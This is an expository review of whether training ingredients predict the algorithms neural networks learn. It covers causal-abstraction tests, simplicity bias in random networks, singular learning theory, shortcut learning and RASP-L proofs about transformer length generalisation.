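# Whether architecture, data and objective predict the algorithms that neural networks learn

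## What it would mean to predict a learned program

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights. A training procedure starts with random weights and changes them little by little until the network's outputs match a collection of examples. The series of steps that the finished network carries out on each input is its learned program, or learned algorithm. Engineers choose the training procedure and the examples, but they do not choose these steps and usually do not know what they are. Machine learning researchers do not yet know how far the steps could be predicted in advance from what goes into the training. This matters most for inputs that nobody has tried, on which two networks with identical test scores can behave quite differently.

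### What goes into training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, describe any deep learning system by four components, the training ingredients. The architecture is a fixed arrangement of simple operations, f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the weights together. The training data are examples, typically inputs paired with the desired outputs. The objective is a formula L(θ) for how badly the network does on those examples; its value is the loss, and lower is better. A language model's loss, for instance, is high when the model gave a low probability to the word that in fact came next. Last comes the learning rule, in its basic form

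θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

The gradient ∇L points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so each step moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. The learning rule also covers settings such as η and the starting weights, which are usually drawn at random from a bell curve of a chosen width. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the data, so the result also depends on the seed, a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the examples.

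Researchers can record every weight and every gradient, and Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity, because the ingredients interact nonlinearly across a huge number of dimensions. Anyone with the ingredients and the random seed can predict the result in a trivial sense, by running the training. A useful prediction has to identify the learned program with less work than training the whole network and taking it apart.

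Most current language models use the same architecture, the transformer. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Its layers then alternate between two operations. Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head takes a weighted average of information from the positions available to it, with weights that add up to one. A feedforward layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative results to zero or does something similar, and multiplies by a second matrix. Each operation adds its result to the running vector at that position, and at the end the model converts the last vector into probabilities for the next token. The architecture fixes the order of these operations and the sizes of the matrices, while training sets the numbers in the matrices, including those that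 determine how each head assigns its weights.

### Six labelled strings

There are eight three-letter strings that use only *a* and *b*. A training set might label *aaa*, *aab* and *aba* "yes", and *bab*, *bba* and *bbb* "no". The rules "starts with *a*" and "has more *a*'s than *b*'s" both fit these six examples, but they disagree on the two missing strings, *abb* and *baa*. For *baa*, the first rule gives "no" and the second gives "yes".

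A small transformer could implement either rule. An attention head that puts all its weight on the first position copies the first letter, and a feedforward layer turns that into an answer. A head that weights all positions equally, with *a* counting as +1 and *b* as −1, computes an average that is above zero exactly when the *a*'s outnumber the *b*'s. Both solutions can bring the training loss arbitrarily close to zero, so a low loss is no evidence for one over the other.

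Other rules also fit the six examples. There are four ways to label the two missing strings, and each gives a complete rule for strings of three letters: the two above, "both conditions hold", and "at least one holds". For strings of five letters, the six examples exclude nothing, which leaves 2³², or more than four billion, possible labellings. Adding *baa* with its label would eliminate one of the two original rules, but any finite training set leaves out some inputs, and the data are compatible with every possible answer on those inputs.

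The no-free-lunch theorem in learning theory states that, averaged over every possible way of labelling the unseen inputs, no learner does better than any other or better than guessing. In the string example, whatever a learner answers for *abb* is right under two of the four labellings and wrong under the other two. The same is true for *baa*, so its average score is one out of two. Learners that do better in practice do so because they favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well, and because that preference happens to suit the problems they meet. Whatever produces the preference is called inductive bias. Since the data don't settle which solution to choose, the bias has to come from the architecture, the objective and the learning rule. Much of the theory concerns one candidate, a bias towards simple solutions.

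Suppose the preference settles on "more *a*'s than *b*'s". That fixes the function, the mapping from inputs to outputs, but many programs can compute it. A network could count the *a*'s and *b*'s separately and compare the totals, or keep a single tally that goes up for each *a* and down for each *b*. For three-letter strings, it could also store a table of eight answers. The two counting programs agree on strings of any length, but the table doesn't cover strings of four letters. Many settings of the weights can also carry out the same program. For example, reordering the neurons in a feedforward layer, along with their connections, changes the weight matrices but not the computation.

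### What to predict, and when

Predictions about a network can be far apart in ambition. For the string task they might look like this:

| Object of the prediction | Example |
|---|---|
| Loss | The training loss will end below 0.01 |
| Behaviour on familiar inputs | The network will answer "yes" to *aab* |
| Behaviour on unfamiliar inputs | The network will answer "no" to *baa* |
| Algorithm | The network will use the first letter and ignore the rest |
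| Circuit | One head in the first layer will put nearly all its share on position one, and particular feedforward neurons will turn the result into the answer |

A correct prediction at one level of the table generally implies correct predictions at the levels above it, but not those below it. In the example of the six strings, even a perfect prediction of the loss and of every familiar answer doesn't determine how the network will answer on *baa*.

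The other scale is when the prediction is made. The strongest kind is made before any training, from the architecture, data and objective alone. A weaker kind extrapolates from runs with a smaller network or less data, and a still weaker kind extrapolates from the early part of the same run. Inspecting the network after training finds the program instead of predicting it, though that program can still be used to predict behavior on inputs that nobody has tried. The strength of a prediction also depends on what the forecaster already knew. "It will learn to count" is a much weaker prediction from somebody who has watched similar networks learn to count on similar strings.

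The established successes are mostly at the top of the table and in the second of these time slots. Simon and colleagues point to scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to a range of training runs and use to decide how to allocate computing power for a larger one, and to methods for carrying settings such as the learning rate from small models to large ones. The theory they see emerging deals mainly with coarse aggregate statistics. That focus is sensible for a science of training, but it doesn't address which of two programs with equal loss a network will learn.

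### When does a network implement an algorithm?

A forecast of which algorithm a network will learn needs a test of whether it came true, and that test is harder to state than the forecast. On the standard view, a network implements an algorithm when parts of the network correspond to the algorithm's steps. Finding the right information inside the network is not enough to show this. Researchers often train a probe, a small model that tries to recover some quantity from the network's activations (the numbers its neurons produce on a given input), but a probe can succeed even when that quantity plays no part in producing the output.

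A causal test changes a network's internal activations and checks whether the output changes as the hypothesized algorithm predicts. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a network that adds three digits, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that the network first adds x and y at some internal location and then adds z. To test it, researchers run the network on 4, 5, 6 and save the activations at that location, which should represent 9. They then run the network on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activations at that location with the saved ones. If the hypothesis is right, the output is 9 + 3 = 12 instead of the usual 6.

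One success proves little, because a different algorithm can produce the same output. If the network instead adds the *last* two digits first, the saved activations stand for 11, and 1 + 11 is also 12. With 4, 5, 7 as the second input, the two hypotheses give different answers, 12 and 13. The full test therefore requires the network to match the algorithm for every pair of inputs. Geiger and colleagues also tried the method on language. They trained a version of BERT, an early transformer, to judge the logical relation between two sentences, using sentences with many quantifiers and negations. It reached 88% accuracy on test examples, and its internals partly matched a tree-shaped logical algorithm. An older kind of network that reached only 46% had no such structure.

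Trained networks rarely represent a variable in its own separate group of neurons, so researchers usually have to describe the activations in new coordinates first, for example by rotating the activation space. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) include this step in their definition of implementation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. A network implements an algorithm if, under some admissible redescription, groups of its internal variables respond to interventions just as the algorithm's variables do. Whether a network meets this definition therefore depends heavily on which redescriptions are admissible.

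If any reversible redescription is allowed, the definition no longer distinguishes one algorithm from another. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that any network can then be matched to any algorithm for the task it solves, under some assumptions, chiefly that no layer loses information about the input and that the network is big enough for the algorithm to fit. Their experiments are more worrying than the theorem, because they perfectly matched untrained language models, with random weights, to an algorithm for working out which of two named people is the recipient in a sentence. A test that an untrained network can pass cannot confirm a prediction about what training produces. The definition does have a partial defence, because the theorem guarantees only that a suitable redescription exists, not that anyone could learn it from limited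 data or that it would work on new inputs. And when the experimenters allowed only linear redescriptions, a near-perfect match appeared only once the model had been fully trained.

Restricting the test to linear maps helps, but the test can still mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) looked for the "carry the one" step in Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model that adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy. Computing 27 + 64 = 91 involves a carry, so replacing the carry variable with its "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81. Plain rotations could not locate such a variable, but a slightly more flexible linear map found one that controlled the answer well. However, when the researchers deleted the two dimensions it occupied, the model still added with 98.8% accuracy, hardly worse than after deleting two random dimensions. The map had combined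 two unrelated directions, one that separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and one that moves the answer up or down by ten. Networks can sometimes compensate for deleted parts, so this result is strong evidence, but not quite proof, that the model does not rely on the variable to add. Passing the causal test looks necessary but not sufficient for implementing an algorithm.

Several algorithms may also pass the causal test on the same network. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough to search exhaustively, and they found 85 different subnetworks that each computed XOR on their own. Each subnetwork could be read as a set of logic gates in about 536 consistent ways on average. They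 also started with two different algorithms and ran the causal test on each, and both passed perfectly. Larger networks had more explanations, while training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number but still left more than one. Nobody has shown that language models have this problem to the same degree. But if "it will learn algorithm A" and "it will learn algorithm B" can both be true of one network, a forecaster has to do more than name an algorithm. They should also specify which redescriptions count and, ideally, where A and B would lead to different behaviour.

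John Morrison, a philosopher at Barnard College, would stop looking for parts altogether. In *Algorithms for Neural Networks*, Morrison (2024) proposes that a network implements an algorithm in virtue of how quickly it learns other tasks. For example, one program for computing 2x + 2 doubles x and then adds 2, while another adds 1 and then doubles the result, 2(x + 1). The two programs give the same output for every input, but further training might distinguish them. The first program needs one change, to its multiplier, to compute 4x + 2, but two to compute 4x + 4. The second needs only one change to compute 4x + 4, which equals 4(x + 1), but two to compute 4x + 2, which equals 4(x + ½). A network that learns 4x + 4 faster than 4x + 2 therefore counts as using something like the second program.

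Morrison, Kriegeskorte and Peters tried this in *Using transfer learning to identify a neural system's algorithm* (2025), with 100 small networks that had all learned 2x + 2 from different random starting weights. They trained each network further on six such pairs of tasks and assigned it a program if at least five pairs indicated the same one. They classed 13 networks as 2x + 2 and 54 as 2(x + 1), and left 33 unassigned. Coin flips would have assigned about 22 of the 100, so the difference in learning speed is real. Accuracy did not reveal this difference, and comparisons of activations and weights showed at most a slight trace of it. A probe could not distinguish the programs either, because it recovered both x + 1 and 2x perfectly from every layer, as expected when each is a simple linear function of the input.

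It is unclear whether this difference should be called a difference in algorithm, and the experimenters add to the doubt with a network they built by hand. It has two weights, both equal to 2, one multiplying x and the other supplying the constant, so its structure suggests that it implements 2x + 2. Under ordinary gradient descent, the network does learn 4x + 2 faster than 4x + 4. With an added penalty for differences between the two weights, it learns 4x + 4 faster, so by Morrison's criterion it now implements 2(x + 1), even though its starting weights are the same and only the learning rule has changed.

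Morrison accepts the consequence that the algorithm a network implements depends on its learning rule and training data. This guarantees a link between training ingredients and program, but part of that link now holds by definition, whereas on the causal view researchers would have to discover it by experiment. The criterion also doesn't apply to a network that can no longer learn, and the extra training it requires might be too expensive for the largest language models.

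In their 2025 paper, Geiger and colleagues defend the opposite choice, a notion of implementation that does not depend on how a system learns. But they concede that a mapping that fits a network's present behaviour may not help predict how the network will handle inputs outside the set used to produce the mapping, or what it will do after more training. For such predictions, they write, understanding how the system learns becomes essential.

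## The preference for simple functions: theory and sampling experiments

When several rules fit the same examples, people tend to choose the simplest, a habit called Occam's razor. In 1964 the mathematician Ray Solomonoff turned it into a formal method of prediction, and deep learning theorists have borrowed from that method to explain why trained networks do well on new inputs. Most of their experiments use tiny networks on tiny problems, because researchers can count the alternative rules only at that scale.

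### Solomonoff's prior

Solomonoff imagined a universal computer, a machine that can run any program, and let coin flips choose the program. Any particular program of l bits then has probability 2^(−l). A 10-bit program gets about one chance in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. In the notation of *Algorithmic Information Theory*, a guide to the field, the prior probability of a string x is

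M(x) = Σ 2^(−l(p)),

where the sum runs over all programs p whose output begins with x. To predict the next symbol, the method discards every program that contradicts the data so far and lets the others vote with their weights. Long programs keep a vote, but short ones count for far more.

*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives a bound on the loss of such a weighted mixture, where a predictor loses −log₂ p bits each time it gives probability p to the symbol that comes next. On any sequence, the mixture's total loss exceeds that of each predictor in it by at most −log₂ of that predictor's starting weight, which is l bits for a weight of 2^(−l). If a 100-bit program predicts the data well, the mixture loses at most 100 bits more than the program in total, even over a million symbols.

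However, a predictor that eventually detects every computable pattern cannot itself be computable. Sterkenburg shows this with an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence by always choosing a next symbol to which the predictor gives a probability of 50% or less. The sequence follows a computable rule, but the predictor never learns it. Every neural network is a computable predictor, so no network can match Solomonoff's ideal. At most, networks might share its preference for short descriptions.

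### From random programs to random weights

The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Leonid Levin proved that a random program outputs x with probability 2^(−K(x)), up to a constant factor. Simple outputs are therefore exponentially more likely than complex ones. A network's weights resemble a program whose output is the function they compute, but Levin's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Networks are not universal computers, nobody can compute K exactly, and the constant factor is unknown.

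Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a weaker result that covers ordinary maps from inputs to outputs. If the map itself has a short description, a short program can run through all the inputs and list every output with its probability. A standard coding method then gives an output of probability P a code word of about 1 − log₂ P bits, so an output that turns up once in a thousand tries gets about 11 bits. Anything probable therefore has a short description, and anything without a short description must be improbable. Applied to networks, the practical version of the bound is

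P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here P(f) is the share of random weight settings that compute the function f. K(f) is now an estimate of complexity, usually based on how far a compression algorithm can shrink the list of the function's outputs. The constant a sets how steeply the bound falls as complexity rises, and b moves the whole bound up or down. Both constants depend on the map and the compression method, but not on f. Dingle and colleagues estimate a as roughly the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, divided by the largest complexity, and take b to be zero by default.

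The practical bound is approximate and requires a simple map. When Dingle and colleagues used a large random matrix as the map, a few outputs still had most of the probability, but they were not especially simple. The bound is also only an upper bound, so complex functions must be rare but simple functions need not be common. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* reports many simple but improbable outputs, including in a perceptron, a network with a single neuron.

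Fink's *Deep-layered machines have a built-in Occam's razor* solves an example small enough to check by hand. A logic gate with two yes-or-no inputs can compute 16 different functions, so a random gate computes each about 6% of the time. Suppose two random gates receive the same two inputs and pass their outputs to a third random gate. There are 16³ = 4,096 ways to choose the three gates but still only 16 functions of the original inputs, and "always yes" now comes up 17% of the time, while "exactly one input is yes" comes up 4% of the time. This happens because layers lose information. If the first two gates respond identically to two different combinations of inputs, the third gate must give the same output for both. With four layers, "always yes" and "always no" together come up 62% of the time, and very deep versions compute almost nothing else.

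Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) ran the first test on actual networks of this kind in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*. The parameter-function map takes each setting of the weights to the function the network computes with those weights. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 neurons and one binary output. Seven bits allow 128 different inputs, so each function is a list of 128 binary outputs, and there are 2¹²⁸ (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) possible functions.

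They drew 100 million random settings of the weights. Some functions came up repeatedly, and the common ones were highly compressible. If all 2¹²⁸ functions were equally likely, the sample would almost certainly have contained no repeats. The network could also compute complex functions, since it reproduced all 1,000 randomly chosen functions that they trained it on. They fitted the bound with a ≈ 0.38 and b ≈ 0. With that slope, 50 extra units of complexity lower the bound by a factor of 2¹⁹, or about half a million. Theory had predicted the exponential shape beforehand, but they fitted the slope to the same sample it describes.

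### Turning the preference down

The preference for simple functions in networks with random weights may not explain why trained networks succeed. One way to test this is to change the preference and keep the rest of the set-up fixed. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) does this on the same 128-input problem, with ten-layer networks. Most modern networks use an activation function (the nonlinear step that each neuron applies to its total input) called ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The preference hardly depends on the size of the random weights with ReLU, but it does with tanh, an S-shaped curve. When the weights come from a narrow bell curve, with standard deviation σ = 1, a tanh network is in an ordered regime, where similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer. As σ rises towards 8, the network enters a chaotic regime,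 where small differences between inputs grow, and the preference for simple functions weakens.

Mingard and colleagues trained both kinds of network until they made no errors on 64 of the 128 inputs, then tested them on the other 64. The σ = 8 networks made far more errors than the σ = 1 networks when the target function was simple, and both did badly when it was very complex. They repeated the training from 1,000 random starts for each of several targets. The σ = 1 networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the σ = 8 networks typically learned a more complex one.

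The preference for simple functions was weaker at σ = 8 but still surprisingly strong, with the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function. The average probability is only 2^(−128), however, so each of those simple functions had a chance of roughly one in 30 trillion. Complex functions were more likely as a group because there are far more of them, with the number of functions of complexity K growing roughly as 2^K. If each has a probability of about 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and the network is about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity, which is close to what Mingard and colleagues found at σ = 1. With a slightly weaker preference, such as 2^(−0.9K), functions of complexity 110 would be, as a group, about a thousand times as likely as functions of complexity 10.

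They then tried to predict the outcome of training with Bayes' rule, which turns a prior (the probability of each function before the data) into a posterior (its probability afterwards):

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S).

S is the training set, and P(f) is the prior probability that random weights produce the function f. P(S | f) is 1 if f gets every training example right and 0 otherwise. P(S), the probability that random weights fit all the examples, is a normalizing constant. So the posterior is the prior with the probability of every function that contradicts the data set to zero and the rest rescaled to sum to 1.

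Summing over all 2¹²⁸ functions is infeasible, so Mingard and colleagues grouped them by complexity and averaged over training sets. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability of about (1 − ε)^m. At an error rate of 10%, the chance of fitting all 64 examples is roughly 0.1%. At each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target, then multiplied by the prior probability of that level. This gave a predicted distribution over the complexity of the function that training would find.

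They compared the prediction with 1,000 training runs by a variant of stochastic gradient descent, the standard learning rule. The prediction followed the main trends for three target functions, several sizes of training set and both values of σ, and it changed little when they averaged over one function or fifty instead of five. This is good evidence that, on this problem, the preference already present in random weights largely determines which function the network learns, and gradient descent mainly finds a function that fits. Some of the same researchers had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier comparison across a range of datasets and architectures.

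It has limits as a forecast, though. To find the functions closest to the target, the researchers had to know the target's answers on all 128 inputs, including those they held back from the network. Someone predicting how a network will behave on untried inputs would not have those answers. The prediction also concerns only how complex the learned function will be, and many different functions have the same complexity.

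On images, the evidence is only qualitative. Mingard and colleagues trained networks on small sets from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten categories). Drawing the starting weights from a wider distribution again made random networks more complex and trained networks less accurate, but the problems were too large for the Bayesian calculation. They offer simplicity as an explanation of why large networks generalise at all, which they treat as a separate question from why one good network beats another. They think much of the recent progress in models such as GPT-4 probably comes from other preferences that the learning rule introduces.

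### What the labels contribute

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues trained standard image networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing the correct labels with random ones. The networks still reached almost zero training error, but did no better than chance on new images. With the true labels, the same architecture and learning rule produced networks that generalised well. Any preference these networks had for simple functions didn't stop them from memorising thousands of arbitrary labels when no simple function fitted.

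Mingard and colleagues tested intermediate cases by training on 1,000 MNIST images with 0%, 25% or 50% of the labels corrupted. The advantage of the networks with the stronger preference for simplicity shrank as more labels were corrupted. In the 128-input problem, Valle Pérez and colleagues found that when the target was more complex, networks learned more complex functions, took more steps to train, and moved their weights further. A very simple function usually can't reproduce the labels produced by a complicated one, so the labels set a lower limit on the complexity of the learned function.

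In this small problem, specifying a full function takes 128 bits, and 64 training examples supply 64 of them. That leaves 2⁶⁴ functions, about 18 billion billion, that fit the training set perfectly, and the network's inductive bias determines which one it learns. By this rough count, the data and the bias contribute equally, but their contributions depend on each other. The preference for simple functions helps only because the target is simple, and the training labels help predict the other 64 only because the bias makes the network generalize from them.

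*Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data* (Chatterjee and Sudijono, 2025) proves that simple data and a strict enough preference for simplicity are together sufficient for generalization. Simple data here means data that a short program generates, such as whole numbers up to N with labels for whether each is prime. Among all the ReLU networks that fit n random examples, the paper takes the one whose weights have the shortest description under a particular compression scheme. In the prime number example, this network's chance of error on a new number is at most a constant times (ln N)/n. A network that always answers "not prime" is wrong on only about one number in ln N, so the bound improves on it only when n is much larger than (ln N)². The proof works because few networks have short descriptions, and a bad one among them is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. However, the theorem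 doesn't show that gradient descent would find the network with the shortest description.

### Counting room instead of bits

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures a solution's simplicity by how much of the surrounding weight space gives nearly the same error, without reference to programs. Consider a toy model with two weights, u and v, that computes u²v·x, when the correct answer is always 0. For x = 1, the squared error is u⁴v², so the model is perfect if u = 0 or v = 0. But the error is not equally sensitive to the two weights. With v = 1, it stays below 0.0001 as long as u is within 0.1 of zero. With u = 1, v has to be within 0.01 of zero, a range one tenth as wide.

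The theory expresses this with a number λ, the learning coefficient. The volume of nearby weights whose error is within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly as ε^λ, which gives λ = ¼ for the first solution and ½ for the second. In a model with d weights that each affect the output independently, λ is d/2, but in a neural network it is often much lower. For example, if a neuron's output has no effect on later layers, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the error.

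For a Bayesian learner, which weighs all settings of the weights by how well they fit the data, the total probability of the region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the free energy:

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss per example, and the logarithm is the natural one. Lower free energy means a more probable solution. Suppose a rough rule has L = 0.10 and λ = 10, and a detailed rule has L = 0.05 and λ = 50:

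| Training examples | F of the rough rule | F of the detailed rule | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 + 69 = 169 | 50 + 345 = 395 | Rough |
| 10,000 | 1,000 + 92 = 1,092 | 500 + 461 = 961 | Detailed |

The switch comes at about 7,100 examples. The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to log n, so with enough data the more accurate rule always becomes more probable. When two solutions have the same loss, like the two rules for the six strings, the one with the smaller λ is more probable at every n, and its advantage grows with n. If the λ values are 10 and 12, for example, it is about a million times as probable at 1,000 examples.

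This formula would be useful for forecasting because it describes a sudden change of solution as the data grow, but it is hard to use before training. Gradient descent is not a Bayesian learner, so the formula might not describe where it stops. Researchers also usually estimate λ around a solution they already have, which lets them compare known candidates but not predict what the candidates will be.

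### Functions or programs?

Some researchers at AI companies and in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, go further and hypothesise that deep learning is a practical form of program synthesis. They think it searches for simple programs that explain the data and builds them from small reusable parts. Solomonoff's method is impossible to carry out because it requires weighing every possible program, but they think gradient descent reaches similar results by adjusting the network's weights. As evidence, they cite small networks in which people have found a compact algorithm, and image networks that detect a car by combining detectors for wheels and windows. They also cite the random-label experiments. A short program can produce the true labels but not random ones, which would explain why the same network generalises when trained on true labels and memorises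 when trained on random ones.

One objection is that much of this evidence is about functions rather than algorithms. A network that generalises well on addition could contain either a compact algorithm or a complete table of sums. Networks with the same architecture also have the same number of weights, so as programs they are literally the same length.

Defenders reply that between the weights and the function there is a third level, the program that the network effectively runs. A network with many inactive neurons in effect runs a smaller program than its size suggests. Gradient descent also depends on the implementation, because two networks that compute the same function can have different surroundings in the space of weights and so change differently with further training. In the toy model above, for example, the two solutions compute the same function but have different values of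 λ. But nobody has yet defined this effective program precisely. Programs are discrete, so it is unclear where on a continuous path between two networks one program would end and the other begin.

The objection seems right about the sampling experiments. In the work of Valle Pérez, Mingard and their colleagues, a function is a list of 128 answers, and P(f) adds up all the weight settings that give those answers, however the network computes them. The bound therefore can't distinguish 2x + 2 from 2(x + 1). A preference for simple functions can narrow down how a network will behave, and it may make a rule more likely than a table that only covers the training examples. Predicting a particular algorithm requires a further argument about which implementations training favours.

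### Simple in which language?

The length of a description also depends on the language. In a programming language with a command for reading the letter at a given position, "starts with *a*" is shorter than "has more *a*'s than *b*'s". In a language whose basic command compares totals, the order could be reversed. Dingle and colleagues rely on the usual defence, the invariance theorem. Under this theorem, switching from one universal language to another changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a translator between the two. But a 1,000-bit translator, negligible for a gigabyte of text, could overturn every ranking among functions only 128 bits long.

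The predictions of two versions of Solomonoff's prior that use different languages would converge as data accumulates. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that this defence fails in practice, because computable approximations to the method lose the guarantee of convergence. Its defenders must therefore either accept that the choice of language matters or keep the guarantee for an uncomputable method that no one can use.

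For neural networks, the architecture takes the place of the language, and researchers can measure which functions it makes simple. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) gave random weights to many kinds of network and measured the complexity of the functions they computed, chiefly by how rapidly the output varied as the input changed. Almost all ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and weight size. With tanh or sine activations, complexity rose steeply with depth and weight size. This fits the way Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions in tanh networks. Layer normalisation, which rescales the activations at each layer, and residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, tended to make the functions simpler. Multiplying activations together, as attention does, tended to make them more complex. Layer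 width made no difference.

Transformers contain parts of both kinds. Teney and colleagues had untrained copies of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, generate sequences of 100 tokens. The sequences were fairly repetitive, and changing the activation function made them more or less repetitive, much as in the simpler networks. So the preference for simplicity depends on particular design choices and isn't a general property of neural networks. Researchers probably kept those choices because the choices worked well for the problems of the time.

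Teney and colleagues also built a network without this preference. Its random functions contain slow and rapid variation in equal amounts, so they look like white noise. Gradient descent could train it, but the trained network was practically useless on new inputs. To try to separate the effect of the architecture from that of the starting point, they took an architecture that favours simplicity and started it from weights that computed a complex function. Training didn't lead to complex solutions.

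A single measure of complexity doesn't fully describe a network's preference, though. In another experiment, the label depended on the remainder when a sum of whole numbers is divided by 10, 7 or 4. Smaller divisors make the pattern change more rapidly. ReLU networks fit the training data in all three versions but generalised only when the divisor was 10. Some networks with other activations solved all three once Teney and colleagues tuned them towards higher complexity, while others failed even with tuning. For transformers, some researchers prefer to measure a function's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that computes it in RASP-L, a small language of transformer-like operations. Anyone arguing that training favours simple goals also needs to specify the language in which simplicity is measured.

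### When the simple solution is the wrong one

A shortcut is a solution that fits the training data by using a feature the designers didn't intend, such as the background of a photograph instead of the animal in it. Shortcuts are often simpler than the intended solution, in which case a preference for simplicity makes a network more likely to learn them. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (Teney, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with images that join a handwritten digit from MNIST to a photograph from CIFAR-10. In training, either half was enough to determine the label. A ReLU network relied on the digits alone, and when only the photograph determined the label, its accuracy was no better than the 10% expected from guessing.

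The researchers then used an outer training loop to design the activation function, which was a flexible curve with about 50 adjustable points. When trained on the same images, the network relied more on the photographs with one curve and more on the digits with another. The researchers found these curves using extra data rather than those training images. Only the desired half predicted the label in the extra data, so they had to decide first which solution they wanted. The effect partly wore off with enough training, and the network went back to relying mainly on the digits.

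The value of a preference for simple functions varied across more than 20 datasets. For image classification, ReLU was close to the best choice, and starting from ReLU, the search arrived at an activation function very similar to GELU, a smooth variant already in wide use. On many of 16 tabular datasets, where a small change in one column can change the answer abruptly, activation functions that favoured more complex functions did better than ReLU. The difference was larger on 22 small algorithmic tasks, such as arithmetic with remainders, where a single activation function designed for all of them averaged 61.5% accuracy, against 19.9% for ReLU.

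Teney and colleagues expected some of these results before running the experiments. They thought ReLU would suit images well and tables, arithmetic and shortcuts badly, partly because networks had struggled with those three before. They could not say in advance which activation function a dataset needed, and the search produced some irregular curves that nobody would have guessed. They list predicting how well an architecture suits a dataset, before any training, as an open problem. Their own method trains one network after another and keeps the changes that work best on held-out examples.

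## Proofs about which rules a transformer extends to longer inputs

One way to test which rule a network has learned is to give it longer inputs than any it saw in training. Answering these correctly is called length generalisation. It rules out lookup tables and any shortcut that works only on short strings, but it can't distinguish between programs that give the same answers at every length.

Since 2023, a fairly small group of researchers, working in overlapping teams, has identified which rules transformers tend to extend to longer inputs. For some kinds of task, they can now predict from the task alone whether a transformer will do so.

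### A programming language for transformers

In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues designed RASP, a programming language whose commands match the operations of a transformer. One kind of command does the same calculation at every position, like a feedforward layer. Another imitates an attention head by selecting, for each position, the positions that pass some test, such as "holds the same letter as this one", and averaging a value over them. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

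RASP can express some programs that a transformer could carry out but would struggle to learn. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) therefore defined a restricted version called RASP-L. Its variables are small whole numbers, and a program can do little with a position number except compare it with another or add or subtract one. It can't halve a position number, for example, because a network that learned to do so for 20 positions would probably need different position vectors for 50.

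Their conjecture is that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy is likely to length-generalise under three conditions:

- Realizability: a single transformer, with one setting of its weights, can solve the task at every length.
- Simplicity: a RASP-L program can express that solution.
- Diversity: the training data rule out every shorter RASP-L program that would go wrong on longer inputs.

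The conjecture is based on a "toy model" in which transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. The model resembles Solomonoff's prior, except that the programming language is chosen to suit the architecture.

The basic example is a counting task. The prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the network has to write 2, 3, 4, 5 and then stop. A short program can do this by looking up the two numbers and the last number written. If nothing has been written yet, it writes the starting number. If the last number equals the end number, it stops, and otherwise it writes the next number. None of these steps depends on the length of the sequence. Networks trained on sequences of up to 50 numbers were almost perfect on sequences of 100, and those trained on 60 or more were almost perfect on sequences of 150, the longest tested. But when all the training sequences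 had the same length, the networks didn't generalise at all. The diversity condition implies this, since a program that always stops after the same number of steps would also fit such data.

Zhou and colleagues found short programs for three more tasks: sorting, finding the most frequent symbol, and copying a sequence without repeats. Networks extended all of these to longer inputs. They failed to extend three tasks with no simple program: addition, copying a sequence with repeats, and parity (whether a string contains an even number of 1s). On addition and parity, they did no better than chance on inputs just five tokens longer than those in training. Earlier studies had reported several of these successes and failures, so this evidence is partly explanation after the fact.

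The experiments that changed the data format are better evidence, because Zhou and colleagues used the conjecture to choose the changes. The natural way to compute parity is to go through the string and flip the answer at every 1, which takes a loop. The researchers labelled each digit with a letter and trained networks to write out the label of each 1, followed by the answer so far, so that each output requires only one step of the loop. All the networks trained on up to 40 digits were perfect on 50 digits. The researchers also did the reverse for the task of finding the most frequent symbol. They added intermediate steps that look natural to people but require a longer RASP-L program, and accuracy fell.

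Addition gave similar results. When the digits were labelled and the answer was written backwards, which matches the order in which carries are worked out, most networks trained on more than 40 digits solved 50-digit sums with the longest possible carries. With the answer in the usual order, networks failed on these sums until the training data included many more long carries.

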